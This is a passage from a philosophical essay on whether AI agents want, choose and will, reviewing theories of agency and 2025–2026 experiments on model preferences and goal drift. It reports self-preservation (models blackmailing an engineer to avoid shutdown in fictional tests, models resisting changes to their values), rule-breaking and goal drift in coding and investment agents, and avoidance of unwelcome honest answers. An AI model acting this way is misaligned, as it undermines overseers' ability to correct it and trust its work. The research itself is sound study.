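Other philosophers think a yes-or-no answer is not informative enough. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by a profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and how well it can act for reasons. Wanting belongs mainly under goal-directedness, and choosing under planning and acting for reasons, but reflective will has no dimension of its own. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) explains that autonomy in this profile means working without outside intervention. This differs from self-determination, because a system can work without intervention while pursuing someone else's goal.

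Jeff Sebo gives reflective will a more prominent place. A 2024 report on AI welfare by Robert Long, Sebo and colleagues describes three levels of agency:

1. An intentional agent pursues goals using beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. A rational agent can also ask whether they are justified, and adopt general principles.

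The bottom level of this scale includes wanting and choosing. Rational and reflective agents differ mostly in how well they reason. Like Chadderdon's scale of machine volition, this scale has no good place for a system that reasons well but wants nothing.

Chai and Railton break agency into seven capacities, so their account can describe uneven abilities that a single scale can't. A dog can't arrange a trip for next month as the trip agent can, but it decides for itself what to chase, while the trip agent waits for someone to ask.

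These accounts explain much about how agents differ, but they leave open whether something is an agent at all. A slightly goal-directed thermostat could have a small amount of agency or none. They also leave open whether goal-directedness involves a real want. People can avoid the question by calling a system "agentic" without calling it an agent, which is often sensible. A hospital that wants to know how long a program can run safely without supervision doesn't need a theory of action. But some decisions require a yes or no. A patient's ability to understand her treatment is a matter of degree, yet a doctor has to decide whether she can consent to surgery. A court may similarly have to decide whether an AI program can be a party to a contract.

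### Responsibility

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) observes that the controversy starts when people connect what makes something an agent with its moral or legal standing. List separates the two. He thinks animals can have free will without being morally responsible, because responsibility also requires an ability to think about right and wrong. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's framework conflates functional autonomy with responsibility. List explicitly denies that one implies the other, but he invites the confusion by basing his conditions for free will on how judges decide who is to blame.

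Dai discusses three conditions for responsibility that List and Philip Pettit proposed in 2011. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options morally, and control which one it takes. If the trip agent books a worse flight because the airline pays it a commission, the choice matters to the traveller, and a language model can explain what is wrong with cheating her. Dai doubted that language models met the control condition, because a model that writes "you should do this" hasn't done it. An agent that can buy tickets isn't limited to writing advice.

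Van Lier notes that we hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on the wall, but not a cat for scratching the couch. The cat's desire was just as strong, but we blame the child because she can understand why what she did was wrong. Although responsibility may well require volition, the cat and the child differ mainly in cognition, which is where language models do best.

Even so, it isn't clear what holding the trip agent responsible would involve. A fine would have no effect on an agent that has no money and no use for any. Engineers could retrain it, but people also repair faulty products without holding them responsible. Some philosophers also think that blame makes sense only if its target can feel guilt. Porter (2024) disagrees in *Moral Agency in Silico*, arguing that responsibility may not require consciousness and that free will comes in degrees.

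According to Aalto University, moral responsibility may move from AI developers to the AI itself, but developers could remain responsible even if the AI becomes responsible too. If a human travel clerk cheats a customer, the company that employs him may still have to pay her back. Whatever philosophers decide about the trip agent, the traveller will likewise want her money from someone able to repay her.

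### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that we can wrong it and not only its owner. Many philosophers think this requires consciousness, or at least the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Long, Sebo and colleagues take seriously an argument that doesn't:

1. A being with robust agency has moral status, even if it feels nothing.
2. Certain abilities, such as planning and reasoning about one's own goals, are enough for robust agency.
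3. Some AI systems may soon have those abilities.
4. So some AI systems may soon have moral status.

They present this as a possibility that AI companies should prepare for, not as something they have established.

The first premise is the most controversial. One case in its favour is that of a woman who asks a friend to burn her diaries after her death. He publishes them instead, and many people think he wrongs her, although she will never feel anything about it. If so, it can be wrong to frustrate someone's aims even when doing so causes no suffering. But she was conscious when she formed the wish, and she cared about it. A clearer test is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. List thinks a zombie could meet his conditions for free will. Anyone who thinks locking it up would do it no wrong should reject the first premise.

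The argument also depends on how robust the agency has to be. If wanting were enough, on a generous theory of desire the traveller might wrong the trip agent every time she cancelled a trip. If reflective will were necessary, dogs and babies wouldn't qualify for moral status through their agency. But they can suffer, and someone who accepts the argument can treat feeling as another basis for moral status.

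Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's work on AI wellbeing suggests a less demanding version, in which a being's life can go better or worse for it if it has desires. But to know what would be good for the trip agent, we would have to know what it wants. Its instructions favour New York and its training may favour other things, so what it wants depends on which preferences last when someone changes the instructions or rewords a question.

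## What language-model agents do when they choose: experiments of 2025 and 2026

Experimenters have looked for lasting preferences in language models by making the models choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They put each question in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. Then they tried to explain all of a model's answers by giving every outcome a utility that varies around an average:

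*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)]

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. If two averages differ by 1 and both values of σ are 1, the model should pick the better outcome 76% of the time. If both are 0.5, it should do so 92% of the time.

The formula predicted choices better for larger models. The largest ones also had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in under 1% of sampled triples. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

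No company would want some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have values and don't just repeat their training text. But they also found that larger models' preferences resemble one another, and suspect that this is because the models share much of their training text. Coherent preferences could therefore still just reflect what people wrote.

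### Do the preferences survive rewording?

A utility function is easy to find if we look at one choice at a time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, its choice follows a standard formula from economics:

*P*(*i*) = *e*<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score the model gives to option *i*, and it serves as a utility. Any model that picks between A and B has such scores, so having them doesn't show that it wants anything. A better test is whether the scores stay the same when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. The models in this study responded coherently to the economic content of their options, but features with no economic relevance also affected their choices.

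In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence by making one option gradually better. To take a made-up example, a model that prefers a drug that relieves a disease to a new public park should also prefer a drug that cures the disease to the park. They used Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes to build 100 ladders of seven steps, each step better than the last, and compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it chose each better step at least as often as any worse one.

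On average, the 16 model versions they tested passed 59.5% of the time. The results for the GPT-5.4 family show that larger models weren't always more coherent:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning first helped all three, though it made another model, GLM-4.5, slightly worse.

This test is strict, because one different answer out of 20 can be enough to fail it. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Their choices mostly moved in one direction along each ladder, with local reversals. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a single consistent ranking than against the models having preferences at all.

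The reversals weren't spread evenly. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on questions about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes a related proposal, that a model contains several rankings, each coherent in itself. Suppose the trip agent's model ranks three flights in these ways, and each ranking governs a third of its choices:

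| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| By price | A | B | C |
| By comfort | B | C | A |
| By punctuality | C | A | B |

The model will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. Its overall preferences are circular, although no single ranking is. In the study, models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than a model with one.

People have conflicting desires too, so inconsistency doesn't show that language models lack desires. But it makes it harder to say what a model as a whole wants, or whose preference an agent is following when it buys flight A.

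### Preferences with consequences

In most of these experiments, the models' answers had no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in described situations, and varied the wording of those situations. But a model that says it would divert an imaginary trolley has only stated what it would do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models do whichever task they picked.

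In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the outputs were the same length, models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The difference was larger in more capable models. This is surprising if preferences only reflect what training rewarded, because companies often train models to do tedious work.

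Models also chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They strongly preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers had written by letting models produce whatever they liked and then working out what question would prompt it. The leisure result shows only that models choose to write the kind of thing they already tend to write. Making a model do the task it picks gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it cares what it does next, which is part of what we want to find out.

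If a preference is a want, it should be able to motivate behavior beyond the choice that revealed it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as policies or saving the lives of particular groups, and could predict new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

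| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote. They could write better, and did when the prompt urged them to. Consequences also had some effect, since the models wrote worse for harmful causes. So the models resemble KD, the apathetic stroke patient, in that a reward didn't increase their effort.

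An agent can prefer one thing to another without working harder for it. A conscientious translator, for example, may do equally good work for a charity she loves and for one she finds dull. The models might also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Even so, the experiment shows that we can't infer a motive from a consistent ranking. The models fit a thin notion of wanting, a disposition to pick one thing over another, better than they fit the notion of a state that pushes towards an outcome by whatever means are available.

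### Working out the right move and making another

Choosing requires more than a preference. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied models that worked out the best option and then took a different one. Their main test was a game with several buttons, each of which pays a different average reward. A player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A well-known rule gives each button a score:

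score = average reward so far + *c*√(ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of presses so far, *n* is how often the player has pressed this button, and *c* sets the value of exploring. The second term is very large for rarely used buttons, and the player always presses an untried button first. In one of the researchers' examples, green has paid 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and nobody has pressed yellow, so a player following the rule presses yellow, while a greedy player presses red.

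The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each and identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. When its reasoning was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time (the paper's introduction says 64%).

This looks like weakness of will, but Austin's dinner guest got a second dessert from giving in, and it isn't clear what the model got from pressing red. The model may be more like Bratman's absent-minded cyclist, who means to stop at the bookshop but rides home out of habit. In another test, the smallest Gemma model mostly repeated whichever button appeared most often in its history, regardless of the reward. When the researchers had the program try every button first, the 27B model played almost as well as the rule. So it could use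 information about rewards, but it didn't gather that information itself, even after writing that it should.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models (2B and 9B parameters) on their own written reasoning. Both lost less reward to bad choices, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for trying new buttons increased exploration further. This shows training can improve a model's choices. It is weaker evidence that training brings action into line with reasoning, because the researchers had measured the gap between them in the 27B model, which they did not train. All three models are small by the standards of 2026, so current agents may not have the same problem.

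A bad choice can come from a slip or from an unexpected preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to tell these apart by estimating both from models' choices. A version that allowed for slips but assumed the models had the intended preferences predicted new choices fairly well, and one that also let the preferences differ predicted them better. At least some of the bad choices therefore seem to come from unexpected preferences.

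### Keeping to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how models execute a goal by having four of them manage a simulated investment fund. An agent's goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and stakeholder emails containing arguments for profit, but no instruction to change its goal. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that an agent put into the right stocks. If an agent normally put in 80% but put in only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

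Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under a plain instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 under one to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

In the harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse they did at switching. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though after the longest first phases it sometimes failed to sell a few stocks from the first phase. The other agents drifted much more, mostly by failing to sell.

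Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because they forgot their instructions as the record grew longer. They replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, and drift mostly fell. When they instead filled the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past actions. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

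In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. Nearly all of them kept to the goal for 30 rounds under pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. In the longest switching test, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the new goal and bought the right stocks, but also kept the stocks they already held.

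When no separate rule protects their commitments, a history full of bad decisions seems to affect these agents as a habit affects a person. But some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the model already held.

An agent that drifts from its instructions may also have changed its mind. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a rule and put arguments against it in the code comments. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others favoured efficiency, convenience or usefulness. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy, whereas poor execution alone should cause about as much drift in either direction. When told to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini was breaking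 the rule in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy.

Some of the comments claimed that the legal department had banned the practice. A human programmer who stopped after reading that might be showing good judgment rather than a weak will. We can't tell from a broken rule alone whether an agent failed to keep its intention or had a reason to give it up.

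### From moral judgment to conduct

Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that teaching models better reasons sometimes changes what they do, even if models can give the right reasons and still act otherwise. The company's researchers had put models into fictional dilemmas, including some where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

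Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Although the models only gave advice in training, their own misbehaviour on a test of misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary by Clauday, reports that in one comparison, training on example responses without ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with deliberation cut it to 3%.

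The result fits R. M. Hare's view that sincere moral judgments guide what people do, because changing the model's judgments about other people's conduct also changed its own conduct. But Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic traces the original misbehaviour mainly to internet text about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. If the model blackmailed the engineer because AIs in such stories behave that way, the training may simply have taught it to continue a different story.

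The two explanations predict different behaviour outside the test. A model that has come to care about honesty should be honest even in situations that look nothing like a story about an AI, while a model that has learned a new story may not be. Anthropic reports that its models have also kept improving on other behaviours in its automated assessment. This is some evidence for the first explanation, though other changes in training may have contributed to the improvement.

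None of this tests reflective will directly. Mazeika and colleagues came closer when they asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. That is a preference about preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires, but the models only stated it. Arike and colleagues cite stronger evidence from 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. But a model that protects its values isn't necessarily reflecting on them, and reflection can also lead an agent to welcome a change in what it wants, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would.

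### A want or a role?

A language model asked to play a villain will start to choose as a villain would. Its ordinary preferences may also be just those of a character, the helpful assistant, that companies trained it to play. Behaviour can't easily settle this, because a model playing a character well would make the same choices as one with those preferences itself. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two models instead.

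They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B while the models read thousands of tasks, and worked out from the models' choices how much they favoured each task. Then they looked for a formula that predicted the second from the first:

predicted preference = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity, *w* gives a weight to each number, and *b* is a constant. The predictions for new tasks correlated with the models' actual preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Mazeika and colleagues had found something similar, but a signal can predict a choice without causing it.

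Gilg and colleagues therefore changed the signal in Gemma, adding a multiple of *w* to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the direction of the change. A random change of the same size had no effect. This result is much better evidence of a want than the model's statement that it would enjoy a task, because it shows that the internal state affects what the model does.

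The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character. In the model's normal role, the signal was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, and in the evil role this reversed. So the model seems to use partly the same machinery to represent what each character favours. The overlap is limited, since the signal learned from the assistant correlated with the evil character's preferences at only 0.24, though this was still higher than the correlation of −0.15 between the assistant's preferences and the evil character's.

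Manipulating the signal could make the model choose a task that went against its role, which the researchers take as evidence that the signal doesn't only reflect what the prompt told the model to like. The signal also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than wanting, such as whether a response is fitting.

Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same across all of a model's roles. If that is right, the model differs from a human actor, who can play a murderer while hoping to catch the last train home. Calling its behavior "only role-play" is then misleading, because that suggests a hidden performer who wants something else. It would be more accurate to say that the model has wants that last as long as the role does. These would be brief for a villain that exists for one conversation, but may be fairly stable for an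 assistant that companies have trained to stay in one role.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also found a preference that depends on identity. Models associated good things with the name of whichever model they took themselves to be at the time. The paper reports evidence that this wasn't role-play, and suggests that models may have a general tendency to treat "me" as good before they know who they are.

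### Starting without being asked

The trip agent waits for an instruction, but newer agents don't always wait for one. In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots. Fortune reported in December that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user has connected. A Dot might notice an interview in the traveller's calendar and look for a flight before she thinks of it.

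*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* uses the term "activation problem" for the difficulty such agents face. An agent might receive an urgent warning from the user's workplace, a burst of family messages and an alert that she hasn't moved for hours. It has to decide whether to do anything, and whether to interrupt her, wait or keep quiet. This takes considerable judgment, which agents that only follow instructions don't need.

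But starting an action is different from having an end of one's own. The Dot looks for a flight because the traveller wants to get to her interview. A smoke alarm also goes off without being asked, and it has no ends of its own. A human assistant has ends of her own even if she acts only when asked. So if a Dot is closer to self-determination than the trip agent, the reason can't be just that it acts without being asked.

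The same paper sorts agents by whether they have a mandate, meaning authority to act on a person's behalf that the person can withdraw. An agent without one is autonomous, even if its goals came from somebody else. This helps us work out who must answer for what an agent does, but not whose ends the agent has. If a user withdrew a Dot's mandate and her provider left it running, the Dot would become autonomous without any change in how it works.

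Menon and colleagues ran a better test. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote its original instructions to say that it should cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but it would be odd to say that profit had become their own end. They may not have noticed the change, and the version of Claude that reasoned first switched easily. Their persistence therefore looks more like continuing an earlier pattern of behavior than pursuing an end of their own.

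The coding agents that broke rules to protect privacy are better candidates for having goals of their own. Their users hadn't given them the goal of protecting privacy, it showed up across different tasks, and GPT-5 mini explicitly planned some of its violations. The goal presumably came from training, so the biologists would say it belongs to the company that trained the model. Someone who thinks upbringing can give people goals of their own has less reason to agree.

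### Proposals for detecting agency

Some researchers want a test of agency that doesn't depend on one experiment. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that a system has "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails because it can't adapt. If someone wires it backwards, so that turning on the heating cools the room, it will keep making the room colder. The trip agent would probably pass a similar test, since it can stop using a website that takes payments but never issues tickets.

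Miehling and colleagues grade each ability separately. They rate a language model's grasp of outcomes as low, because they think it knows only which responses tend to go with which prompts. That seems too low for an agent that can try something, see what happens and try something else. Their definition also covers only the freedom to choose means and leaves the choice of ends to stronger notions of agency, so a system could get the highest grade on every ability without any self-determination.

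Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency. The best poker player at the table can lose because of bad cards, and two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. They propose looking at how a system processes information:

- **Class I** systems react to an input without remembering earlier ones.
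- **Class II** systems have a memory, but process information by fixed rules.
- **Class III** systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough.

The trip agent is hard to classify. Its model's weights don't change while it works, which suggests Class II. But it can write itself a note never to use a certain airline, and it will then treat the same list of flights differently. The note could count as a new rule or as a new memory. The same problem arises for brains. When someone learns from experience, the connections between her neurons change, and we could call those connections part of her memory and the laws of chemistry her fixed rules. Unless there is a principled way to tell a system's rules from its memory, the test can't exclude the trip agent without risking excluding people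 too.
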